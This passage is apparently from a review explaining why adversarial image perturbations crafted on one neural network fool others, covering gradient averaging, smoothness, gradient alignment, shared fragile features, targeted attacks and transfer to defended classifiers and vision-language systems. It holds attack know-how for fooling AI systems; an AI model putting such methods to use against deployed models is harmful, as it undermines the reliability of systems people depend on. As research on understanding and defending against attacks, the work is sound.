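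| Source | Target | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 47.7% | 71.1% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The gain came from the averaging rather than from the averaged attack's far fewer steps. Taking fewer steps might have helped by reducing overfitting to the source, but a plain attack with five steps did no better than the one with 100. The five-step attack succeeded 15.9% of the time from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 and 58.7% in the other direction.

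An attack on $\ell_\sigma$ also favors examples that withstand noise, so these results alone don't show whether the benefit comes from a better direction or a flatter endpoint. The one-step attack provides better evidence because it averages gradients around the original image and moves every pixel value to the limit, without evaluating the model around the resulting example. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the success of this attack from 71.6% to 90.0% from a ResNet-20 to a DenseNet, and from 72.0% to 90.5% in the other direction. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the direction of the perturbation, though the resulting examples may also be flatter.

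Averaging cannot supply a shared direction that the source never learned. Wu and colleagues also used LeNet, a small network that classified only 76.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, as a source. Examples made on LeNet fooled the ResNet-20 in 30.8% of cases with the plain iterative attack and 31.7% with the averaged one. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's inaccurate decision boundary differs from those of the better networks.

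The attack also works best with a moderate amount of noise. Too little leaves the local detail in place, and too much averages over images so different that their gradients carry little information about the original. Success was highest at about 15 levels for a ResNet-18 source and about 20 for a DenseNet-161. At 15 levels, the noise is about as long as the largest perturbation the attack allowed.

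### Why transfer works better in one direction

The table also shows that DenseNet-121's examples fool VGG-13 far more often than VGG-13's examples fool DenseNet-121. Wu and colleagues argue that similar decision boundaries can't explain this difference, because the similarity between two models' boundaries is the same in both directions.

But transfer also depends on asymmetric quantities. For a flat target boundary, an example transfers when $L\cos\theta>r$, where $r$ is the distance from the image to the *target's* boundary. Suppose A's boundary is 0.1 units from the image and B's is 0.4 units away, and an attack on either model moves the image 2 units along that model's gradient. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.1, each attack moves the image 0.2 units towards the other model's boundary. B's example fools A, but A's example doesn't fool B, even though both boundaries are flat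 and the cosine is the same in both directions.

Results from Demontis and colleagues closely match this calculation. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including two linear support vector machines, one with a weak penalty on large weights and one with a strong penalty. The average cosine between their gradients was about the same in both directions, 0.32 and 0.35. The two values can differ because the source and target had different training images. With perturbations of length 2, examples made on the strong-penalty model fooled the weak-penalty model on 80% of images, while the reverse attack succeeded on 11%.

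The difference comes from how far the images lie from the target's boundary. A direct attack of length 1 made the weakly regularised machine wrong on 96% of images and the strongly regularised one wrong on 19%. At a cosine of 0.35, a transferred attack of length 2 moves an image about 0.7 units towards the strongly regularised machine's boundary. Fewer than 19% of the images lie that close, so the observed 11% is about what one would expect.

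Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient have a second asymmetry. Suppose that, for an image with three pixels, A's loss has the gradient $(10,1,1)$ and B's has $(1,-1,-1)$. The signs agree only at the first pixel. An attack made on B changes the pixels by $\varepsilon(1,-1,-1)$, which raises A's loss by $8\varepsilon$. An attack made on A changes them by $\varepsilon(1,1,1)$, which lowers B's loss by $\varepsilon$. Because the attack makes every change equally large, its success depends on whether the signs agree at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

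The distance to the target's boundary explains only a little of the gap between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. If it were the main cause, VGG-13 should be much easier to fool than DenseNet-121 whichever source the attacker uses. But Wu and Zhu found that five-step examples made on one ResNet fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time and DenseNet-121 49.2%, while those made on another fooled them 41.6% and 46.9% of the time. The two networks are about equally easy to fool, but VGG-13 is a poor source for attacks on networks outside its own family.

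The gap between the two directions of transfer can widen as the attack takes more steps. With a single step, DenseNet-121's examples fooled VGG-13 47.6% of the time, and VGG-13's examples fooled DenseNet-121 19.1% of the time. With five steps, the first rate rose to 58.7% and the second fell to 15.9%. Each step after the first follows the source model's gradient at the point the previous step reached, so the attack's path depends on the source and can differ between the two directions. The extra steps on DenseNet-121 apparently exploited weaknesses that VGG-13 shares, while those on VGG-13 apparently fitted the examples more closely to VGG-13 itself.

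Averaging helps VGG-13 a great deal, but the asymmetry remains. In the comparison with equal numbers of gradients, the gap between the two directions narrowed only from 38 to 33 percentage points. The roughness that averaging over this much noise can remove is therefore not the main reason VGG-13 is a poor source.

The argument about symmetry shows that a single number for how similar two models are can't predict transfer in both directions. It doesn't rule out decision boundaries as the cause, because swapping the source and target models also changes the examples.

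### Simpler models as sources

Demontis and colleagues also asked which models make the best sources. They used the term complexity for a model's capacity to fit its training data, and controlled it mainly through the penalty on large weights. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of five kinds of classifier on images not used to train the targets. They tried each source's examples on twelve targets, including two random forests. The table gives the targets' average error rate for perturbations of length 2.

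| Kind of source | Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier (linear) | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 56% | 66% |

The strongly regularised version was the better source in every case, even when the sources had only a fifth of the training images. It was also the better source for Android malware. With perturbations of length 5, most of the differences on the digits were small, because nearly every example fooled most targets.

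The first three rows can't be evidence that smoother losses produce examples that transfer better. These classifiers are linear, and the attack used a loss that is linear in the classifier's score, so the gradient is the same everywhere for both versions. Neither version has local detail to average away, and both are perfectly smooth if smoothness is measured by how quickly the gradient changes.

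The difference lies in how much the gradient depends on the training images. Training the weakly regularised linear machine twice on separate samples gave gradients with an average cosine of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for the strongly regularised version. A weak penalty lets the weights fit quirks of the training sample, and a perturbation that follows those weights includes many quirks that another model won't share. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image can't remove these quirks, because they are the same at every copy.

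To measure it, Demontis and colleagues define the variability of the loss as its variance at a fixed image when the source's training set changes:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(x,y)\big]^2.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over training sets, estimated from ten. The paper compares $V$ only between models of the same kind, and among these, sources with higher variability produced examples that transferred less well. However, $V$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores of a linear classifier by 10 makes $V$ 100 times as large without changing the direction of any attack, and strong regularisation both reduces this scale and makes the direction more consistent.

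Gradient alignment doesn't have this problem, because the cosine between two gradients doesn't depend on their lengths. They divided the error rate of each transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the same target. The correlation between this ratio and gradient alignment was 0.91 on the digits, with perturbations of length 1, and 0.69 on the Android data. These models are small, and their gradients align far better than those Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet, which were nearly perpendicular.

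Wu and Zhu found a similar result for networks of increasing depth. On handwritten digits, one-step examples made on a network with no hidden layers (a linear classifier) fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time. The reverse attack succeeded 31.2% of the time. The eight-layer network was the worst source for every target they tried. On CIFAR-10, however, deeper sources sometimes did better. A ResNet-56's examples fooled a ResNet-20 slightly more often than a ResNet-44's did.

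### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training is one way to make a deep network a smoother source. Each training step searches for the perturbation within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ that most raises the network's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A larger budget makes the network harder to fool directly. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied how such networks perform as sources.

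On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, transfer first rose and then fell as the training budget grew. The best budget depended on the dataset and the length of the attack. On ImageNette, with changes of up to 8 levels, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 59.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller and less consistent. With changes of up to 4 levels, examples from an adversarially trained source fooled VGG-16 more often than those from an ordinary source (50.3% against 42.3%) but fooled DenseNet-121 less often (65.3% against 70.7%).

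Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between loss smoothness and gradient alignment. They measure smoothness by $\lambda$, the largest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction, averaged over images. A smoother network has a smaller $\lambda$. As the training budget grew, $\lambda$ fell quickly and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the network much smoother and reduces alignment only slightly, but increasing it further mostly reduces alignment.

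Their reason why adversarial training lowers $\lambda$ comes from expanding the loss around a training image. If $g$ is the length of the gradient, the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by at most about

$$\varepsilon g+\tfrac12\lambda\varepsilon^2.$$

They assume that the image is at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient $g$ is zero. Only the second term then remains, so training against the perturbation penalises $\lambda$. But at most images $g$ isn't exactly zero, and the first term is larger than the second when the perturbation budget is small enough, so adversarial training must also shrink the gradient.

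In the earlier logistic example, raising the scale $k$ of the score changed the rate at the boundary in proportion to $k^2$ but left every label and the direction of the gradient the same. These attacks use only that direction, so some of the fall in $\lambda$ may reflect lower confidence without making the source more useful to an attacker. The ratio $\lambda/g$ would be a better guide because it describes how quickly the gradient turns.

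They hypothesize that alignment falls because adversarial training trains the network on images unlike natural ones. Many adversarial examples lie away from the surface of natural images, and a larger perturbation budget moves them further from it. Networks trained on different distributions of images should then have different gradients.

This was tested by changing the training data in other ways. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, Cutout hides part of each image, and label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the correct label's probability. On CIFAR-10, all four lowered the average cosine between a ResNet-18 source and an ordinary VGG-16 target, from 0.141 with an ordinary source to 0.103 with Cutout and to between 0.035 and 0.047 with the other three.

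Label smoothing is the clearest case of a smoother source that transfers worse. It lowered $\lambda$ on both datasets, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. But with changes of up to 8 levels, the attack success rate against VGG-16 fell from 71.4% to between 44.8% and 46.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that smoothness alone makes a good source.

### Smoothness and alignment together

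A better test would change the smoothness without changing the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this with various gradient penalties, including one on the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image and another on the gradients of the class scores. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead searches for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 source and a VGG-16 target.

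| How the source was trained | Cosine with the target's gradient | Transfer, up to 4 levels | Transfer, up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the score gradients | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and penalty on the score gradients | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

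Penalizing the loss gradient left the cosine almost unchanged but improved transfer by 13 and 22 percentage points. The cosine compares gradients only at the original image. If the source's gradient turns slowly, its direction there stays useful as the attack moves away from that image, so two sources with equal cosines can produce quite different perturbations.

This also explains why smoothness should matter more for longer perturbations. In the earlier guarantee for a curved target, the progress from alignment grew in proportion to the length $L$, while the possible loss from curvature grew with $L^2$. An attack that follows a turning source gradient should show a similar pattern. The table is consistent with this, since the penalty on the loss gradient does worse than the penalty on the score gradients at 4 levels, where alignment counts for more, but slightly better at 8.

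The correlations on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested sources trained by all these methods against four targets on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 as the target, the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.54 to 0.75 as the permitted change grew from 4 to 16 levels, while the correlation between alignment and transfer fell from 0.91 to 0.76. The correlation with alignment fell less consistently on ImageNette.

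Across all targets and perturbation sizes, the correlation with transfer ranged from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness and from 0.59 to 0.92 for alignment. A linear model using both explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in transfer. The source's accuracy had little correlation with transfer. This doesn't contradict the LeNet result, because these sources were mostly accurate and differed from one another much less than LeNet differs from a ResNet.

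The source models behind these correlations differ in more than smoothness and alignment, and many were trained with the same method at different strengths, so the correlations don't show that changing one factor alone would have the predicted effect. For example, SAM produces less smooth networks than the penalty on the loss gradient does, yet on CIFAR-10 it made the better source in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, the gradient penalty made the better source in 11 of 12.

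Closer alignment does not guarantee better transfer either. A Mixup source has a cosine of 0.160 with a Mixup target, about four times the 0.038 of an ordinary source, but it fooled the target only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary source. The trade-off may explain this, since Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 networks less smooth.

### Whether robust models make better sources

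The results of two studies from late 2025 seem to conflict on whether more robust source models produce examples that transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* found that examples from adversarially trained networks transfer better than those from ordinary ones. A study published a month earlier compared 68 defended models and found no clear link between a source's robustness and how well its examples transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5.

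The two results are compatible because the first compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, while the second concerns the trend among models that all have some defence. Suppose examples from an ordinary source succeed 50% of the time, and examples from five defended sources, ordered from least to most robust, succeed 60%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Every defended source beats the ordinary one, but the correlation between robustness and transfer among the five is zero. The rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found could produce this pattern.

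Defences also affect the loss differently. Adversarial training smooths it, but other defences can make a model harder to attack directly by making its gradients less useful. Such a model would be a poor source of transferable examples. A group of models that includes both kinds of defence could show almost any correlation between robustness and transfer.

The choice of targets matters at least as much. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the target was a VGG-16 trained adversarially with a budget of 0.05. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled it 22.5% of the time, and examples made on a ResNet-18 trained in the same way as the target fooled it 69.6% of the time. Against ordinary targets, the advantage of adversarially trained sources shrinks and eventually disappears as their training budget grows. Examples from a strongly robust source can therefore transfer very well to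 robust targets and poorly to ordinary ones, so a single correlation for each source is not very informative without the list of targets used.

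## Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Smoothness can explain why an attack close to one that fools the target model also works, but it doesn't explain why an attack on the source model would be that close. The linear and quadratic models trained on altered images of 3s and 7s were both very smooth, yet they failed on different inputs. Ordinary networks often fail on the same inputs, and the leading explanation is that they learned the same patterns from their training data.

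### Predictive patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that predict the class well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

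$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,$$

meaning that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, or fragile.

A toy case shows why two models would learn the same fragile feature. Suppose each image has a label $y=\pm1$ and consists of two normally distributed numbers, $a$ and $b$, that are independent given $y$. The number $a$ has mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.5, and $b$ has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.02. A classifier that uses only $a$ is wrong 2.3% of the time, and one that uses only $b$ less than once in a million. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, so it labels the image by the sign of $4a+250b$. A typical image $(1,\,0.1)$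 is then only 0.116 from the boundary, and the shortest path there is almost entirely along $b$.

Another classifier trained on enough images of the same kind would learn nearly the same ratio of weights, whatever weights it started with, so an attack on either classifier would change $b$ and fool both.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a different class, then stored the perturbed image with that class as its label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

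| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test. If it relabels every dog as "cat", a network that learned the visible shape of dogs would call ordinary dogs "cat" and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% with ten classes means that the network learned a good deal from the perturbations that also applies to unperturbed photographs.

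Gabriel Goh raised another possible explanation for the random-label results. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the new label. Random labels are uncorrelated with the original feature, but the shift creates a small correlation that a network could learn from. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the point and reply that assigning labels by a fixed rule prevents this, because a shift of 0.1 can't cancel a visible pattern that predicts the wrong label.

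Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's weights. It could still be copying the features the old network uses, but they say this is their own hypothesis. Copying features that hold only for the old network would not produce correct labels on new photographs.

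In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set that a ResNet-50 had produced with the fixed rule. The architectures that then scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features. However, five architectures are few, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might also score higher and be fooled more often.

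### Adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach

An adversarial example can fool one model without using features that other models share. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that make one ResNet18 give a chosen wrong label while ten other ResNet18s keep the correct one. He then tested them on a newly trained ResNet18 not used in the search. With changes of up to 8 levels, the new network gave the chosen label to standard adversarial examples 52.1% of the time and to Nakkiran's 0.8% of the time. Both kinds fooled the model they were designed to fool in over 98% of cases.

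Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the label that the rule assigns to their visible class, so it had learned the visible patterns and little else. With standard examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network still relied more on the visible patterns, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found in their own set. How much a network learns from the perturbations evidently depends on the attack that made them, since limiting their Euclidean length instead gave the fragile patterns a slight lead, at 33.2% to 27.3%.

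Engstrom and colleagues reply that their claim is only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a model's "bugs" will therefore not remove the problem. They also count Nakkiran's result in their favour, because his examples do not transfer and models do not learn useful features from them, so the result fits the same trend line as the five architectures. They seem right about transfer. The two sides agree that a network has weaknesses of both kinds, useful features and bugs, much like the shared and initialization-specific parts that He and colleagues separated by retraining.

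Nakkiran's experiment also helps in judging the argument from smoothness. The source and the new network had the same architecture and training data, and the limit on each pixel value and the smoothness of the targets were the same for both kinds of example. Only the choice of perturbation differed, yet transfer almost vanished. However, besides leaving out the shared part, his search rewarded perturbations that made the ten other networks more confident in the correct label, so it may have moved images away from the boundaries that all these networks share.

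Smoothness and shared features therefore explain different steps of transfer, and both explanations can be true. Shared features can give the source's perturbation a small component that points towards the target's boundary, and a nearly flat boundary keeps the rest of the perturbation from cancelling that component's effect. Smoothness wouldn't produce transfer between models with no features in common, and it wouldn't be needed to explain transfer if the models had identical gradients everywhere.

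*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes how a shared weakness might arise without being a useful pattern in the data. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Raising one concept by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change the reading of one concept by nudging several others.

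According to the paper, correlations in the data constrain how the concepts are arranged, so networks with similar representations should have the same interference and share adversarial examples. The paper presents superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of such weaknesses. If this is correct, a weakness could transfer between models even if it is a by-product of how networks store information, which makes the choice between "bugs" and "features" less sharp than it appeared in the 2019 exchange.

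### Whether models agree on the wrong label

If two models rely on the same features, the target should usually give the source's adversarial example the same wrong label as the source, because a pattern that predicts "frog" should push both models towards "frog". The argument from smoothness leads to the same prediction. A shared wrong label is better evidence of a common cause than the target merely getting the example wrong, since a perturbation that only spoils the image could make the two models fail in unrelated ways.

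Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, measured how often two models make the same mistake on three ten-class image datasets. They used only images that both models classified correctly, and only adversarial examples that fooled the source, the model they were made to attack. They then recorded whether the target, the other model, gave the correct label, the source's wrong label or a different wrong label. Most of the examples that fooled the target got the same wrong label from both models. If the target had chosen among the nine wrong labels at random, it would have matched the source about 11% of the time.

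Targets that the source's examples fooled more often also made the same mistake as the source more often, with a correlation above 0.99. That correlation is less informative than it looks because same mistakes are part of the total, so the two measures must rise together if different mistakes stay roughly constant across targets. A more informative result is that same mistakes became rarer as the distance between the two models' boundaries grew, with a correlation stronger than −0.90. Waseda and colleagues measured that distance along the source's gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues had done.

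The source and target models always made some different mistakes. In one test with targeted one-step attacks, these made up about 20% of the results, although both models had the same architecture and had started from the same weights. They occurred even when the target was an earlier version of the source, saved partway through training. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes but no fewer different ones. If, for example, same mistakes rise from 40% to 80% of the results while different mistakes stay at 10%, agreement among the fooled cases rises from 80% to 89%. That increase fits the argument from smoothness, but the argument doesn't predict the labels that the target gives to the remaining 10% of examples, where the mistakes differ.

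Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can contain fragile patterns of several classes at once, and that models weight these patterns differently. The supplement to the published version of *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) gives a simple mathematical example with 1,000 weak features, each averaging $0.11y$ with standard deviation 1. Model A gives the features weights rising from 1 to 1,000, and model B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both models are right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker flips the sign of the average of each of the first 500 features, A is still right about 93% of the time, while B is wrong about 93% of the time.

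The cosine between the two models' gradients in this case is 0.5, far higher than in any pair of deep ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues measured. Even so, reversing half of the 1,000 features can fool one model without fooling the other, while reversing all of them would fool both nearly every time. Whether models that share features also share a given mistake depends on which of those features the attack changes.

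To test the idea on real networks, researchers searched for a single perturbation that makes two networks give two different chosen labels. With two ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights, the search succeeded for 92.0% of CIFAR-10 images. New networks were then trained on these perturbed images. They classified 50–54% of ordinary test images correctly when trained with the first network's wrong labels, and about 59% when trained with the second's. The same perturbed images therefore contained useful patterns for two different wrong classes.

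These results support the explanation, but the search had access to both networks, so they don't measure how often ordinary attacks mix patterns this way. Some training runs also gave odd results. A new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% accuracy when trained on labels from one VGG-16, but only 11.0%, close to guessing, when trained on labels from another VGG-16 that had started from the same weights. This gap may be due more to the training run than to the patterns.

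### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Targeted transfer is difficult partly because the boundary with a chosen class is usually further away than the nearest boundary. An untargeted attack can cross the nearest boundary, whichever class lies behind it. Suppose the target model's nearest boundary is 0.1 from the input and its boundary with the chosen class is 0.3 away. A perturbation of length 2 whose cosine with the direct route to each boundary is 0.1 moves 0.2 towards each. That is enough to cross the nearest boundary but not the other, although a direct perturbation of the same length would cross either.

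Forcing an image into an arbitrary class may also make an attack rely more on features specific to the source model. Waseda and colleagues found signs of this on photographs of aircraft in 100 classes. When targeted examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the VGG-16 gave the same wrong label in only 6.0–9.8% of cases, depending on the attack, compared with about 1% for random choice. Untargeted examples produced the same label at a high rate, and when the two networks disagreed, they tended to name two aircraft from the same manufacturer. With one-step targeted attacks, the VGG-16's label more often belonged to a different manufacturer. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* suggests that reliance on source-specific features is a cause, but leaves the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks partly unexplained.

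If that is the obstacle, examples made on a source with fewer private features should transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, made targeted examples on ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. The table shows how often each target model gave the chosen label. The column headings give the Euclidean length of the perturbations used to train the source. A length of 0.1 is only about 0.07 of a level per pixel value in a 224 by 224 image.

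| Target | Ordinary source | Trained against 0.1 | Trained against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks made on the very slightly robust source model worked best against the convolutional targets, while attacks made on the more robust source worked better against the two transformers. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every ordinary network they tested, and that ordinary networks share much less with one another. They suggest that a source trained beyond a certain level of robustness no longer uses fragile features that ordinary targets still rely on, so its attacks don't alter those features.

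They support this with attacks that target the values in the source's second-to-last layer instead of a label. These attacks transferred to ordinary networks much better from slightly robust sources than from ordinary or very robust ones. But a little adversarial training also makes a source smoother, and in the work on the trade-off between smoothness and similarity, its gradient became *less* aligned with those of ordinary targets. Both kinds of attack are made on the source, so a smoother source could improve both without sharing more features with the target. The second test therefore doesn't separate the effect of smoothness from that of shared features.

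An earlier study by the same researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), suggests why slightly robust networks might share so much. It proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of patterns that people can see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. Two networks that both recognise cats would then be likely to share these features.

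They trained networks on relabelled sets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only the features of a robust network. Networks trained on random labels scored 21–23% on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. Networks trained on labels set by a fixed rule, which makes visible patterns count against the correct answer, scored only 11–14%. On nine broad ImageNet classes, the figure was 22–25%, about twice the rate of guessing. Some fragile features are clearly tied to visible ones, but the margin over guessing on CIFAR-10 is small enough that many others may not be.

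### Features that depend on the training task

Similar data may not be enough for two models to share fragile features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and fragile features from networks trained on labelled images. They then used these features to train networks without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. To measure how much each network had learned about the classes, they put a linear classifier on top of it.

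For CIFAR-10, they compared each result with the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. Robust features kept at least 79% of that accuracy under every method, including training with labels, while fragile features kept as little as 31%, depending on the method. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. They call fragile features "shortcuts" tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the earlier result that the ordinary ResNet-50's targeted examples almost always failed on CLIP.

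This narrows the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues but does not overturn it. Most of the networks in transfer experiments learned to predict labels, so they shared both the data and the task. The data still matter when the task stays the same. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which studied sensor readings rather than images, found that adversarial examples transferred very well between models trained on the same dataset and poorly between models trained on different ones.

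### Weaknesses that defended systems share

Models can also share the task of being robust. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences with the same aim end up with the same weaknesses. They worried that the usual limit of 16 levels on changes to an image overstates transfer, because changes that large may damage the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and three ordinary targets, the best attack's average success rate fell from 71.9% at 16 levels to 14.3% at 4 levels. Its targeted success rate fell from 11.7% to 0.3%.

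The condition $L\cos\theta>r$ already predicts a drop for shorter perturbations, so the first drop doesn't prove that damage was responsible. The targeted result at 16 levels is better evidence of shared features, because general damage would rarely produce the label the attacker chose.

Adversarial examples transferred more often between adversarially trained (robust) classifiers than between ordinary ones. With perturbations of 4 levels, a plain iterative attack transferred between four robust classifiers 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary targets. The robust classifiers were hard to fool even with direct attacks, which succeeded only 14–42% of the time. Transferred attacks succeeded 10–32% as often as direct ones. The study also mapped which pixel values most affected each network's loss, and in which direction. The maps of two robust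 classifiers resembled each other, while those of other pairs were almost unrelated.

Sharing an architecture did not ensure that adversarial examples transferred between models. With the same attack, 0.4% of examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50, and 5.6% of those made on the robust model fooled the ordinary one.

Attacks transferred most often between purifiers, which try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. An attack prepared against one purifier succeeded 58–96% of the time against eight others, which ranged from simple blurring to methods that rebuild the image with a generative model. All of these systems passed the cleaned image to the same classifier, so these rates don't measure transfer between separately trained classifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the shared classifier can't fully explain the high rates, since attacks prepared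 against simple blurring mostly failed against the stronger purifiers.

The last test used vision-language systems, which answer questions about images. The systems shared a language model and differed only in the encoder, the network that turns the image into numbers for the language model. Adversarial examples made with the ordinary CLIP encoder changed the answers of systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one of the three robust encoders changed the answers of systems using another 6–12% of the time, compared with 13–14% for direct attacks. The robust encoders are all adapted from CLIP, so some of their shared weaknesses may come from CLIP and not from the training for robustness.
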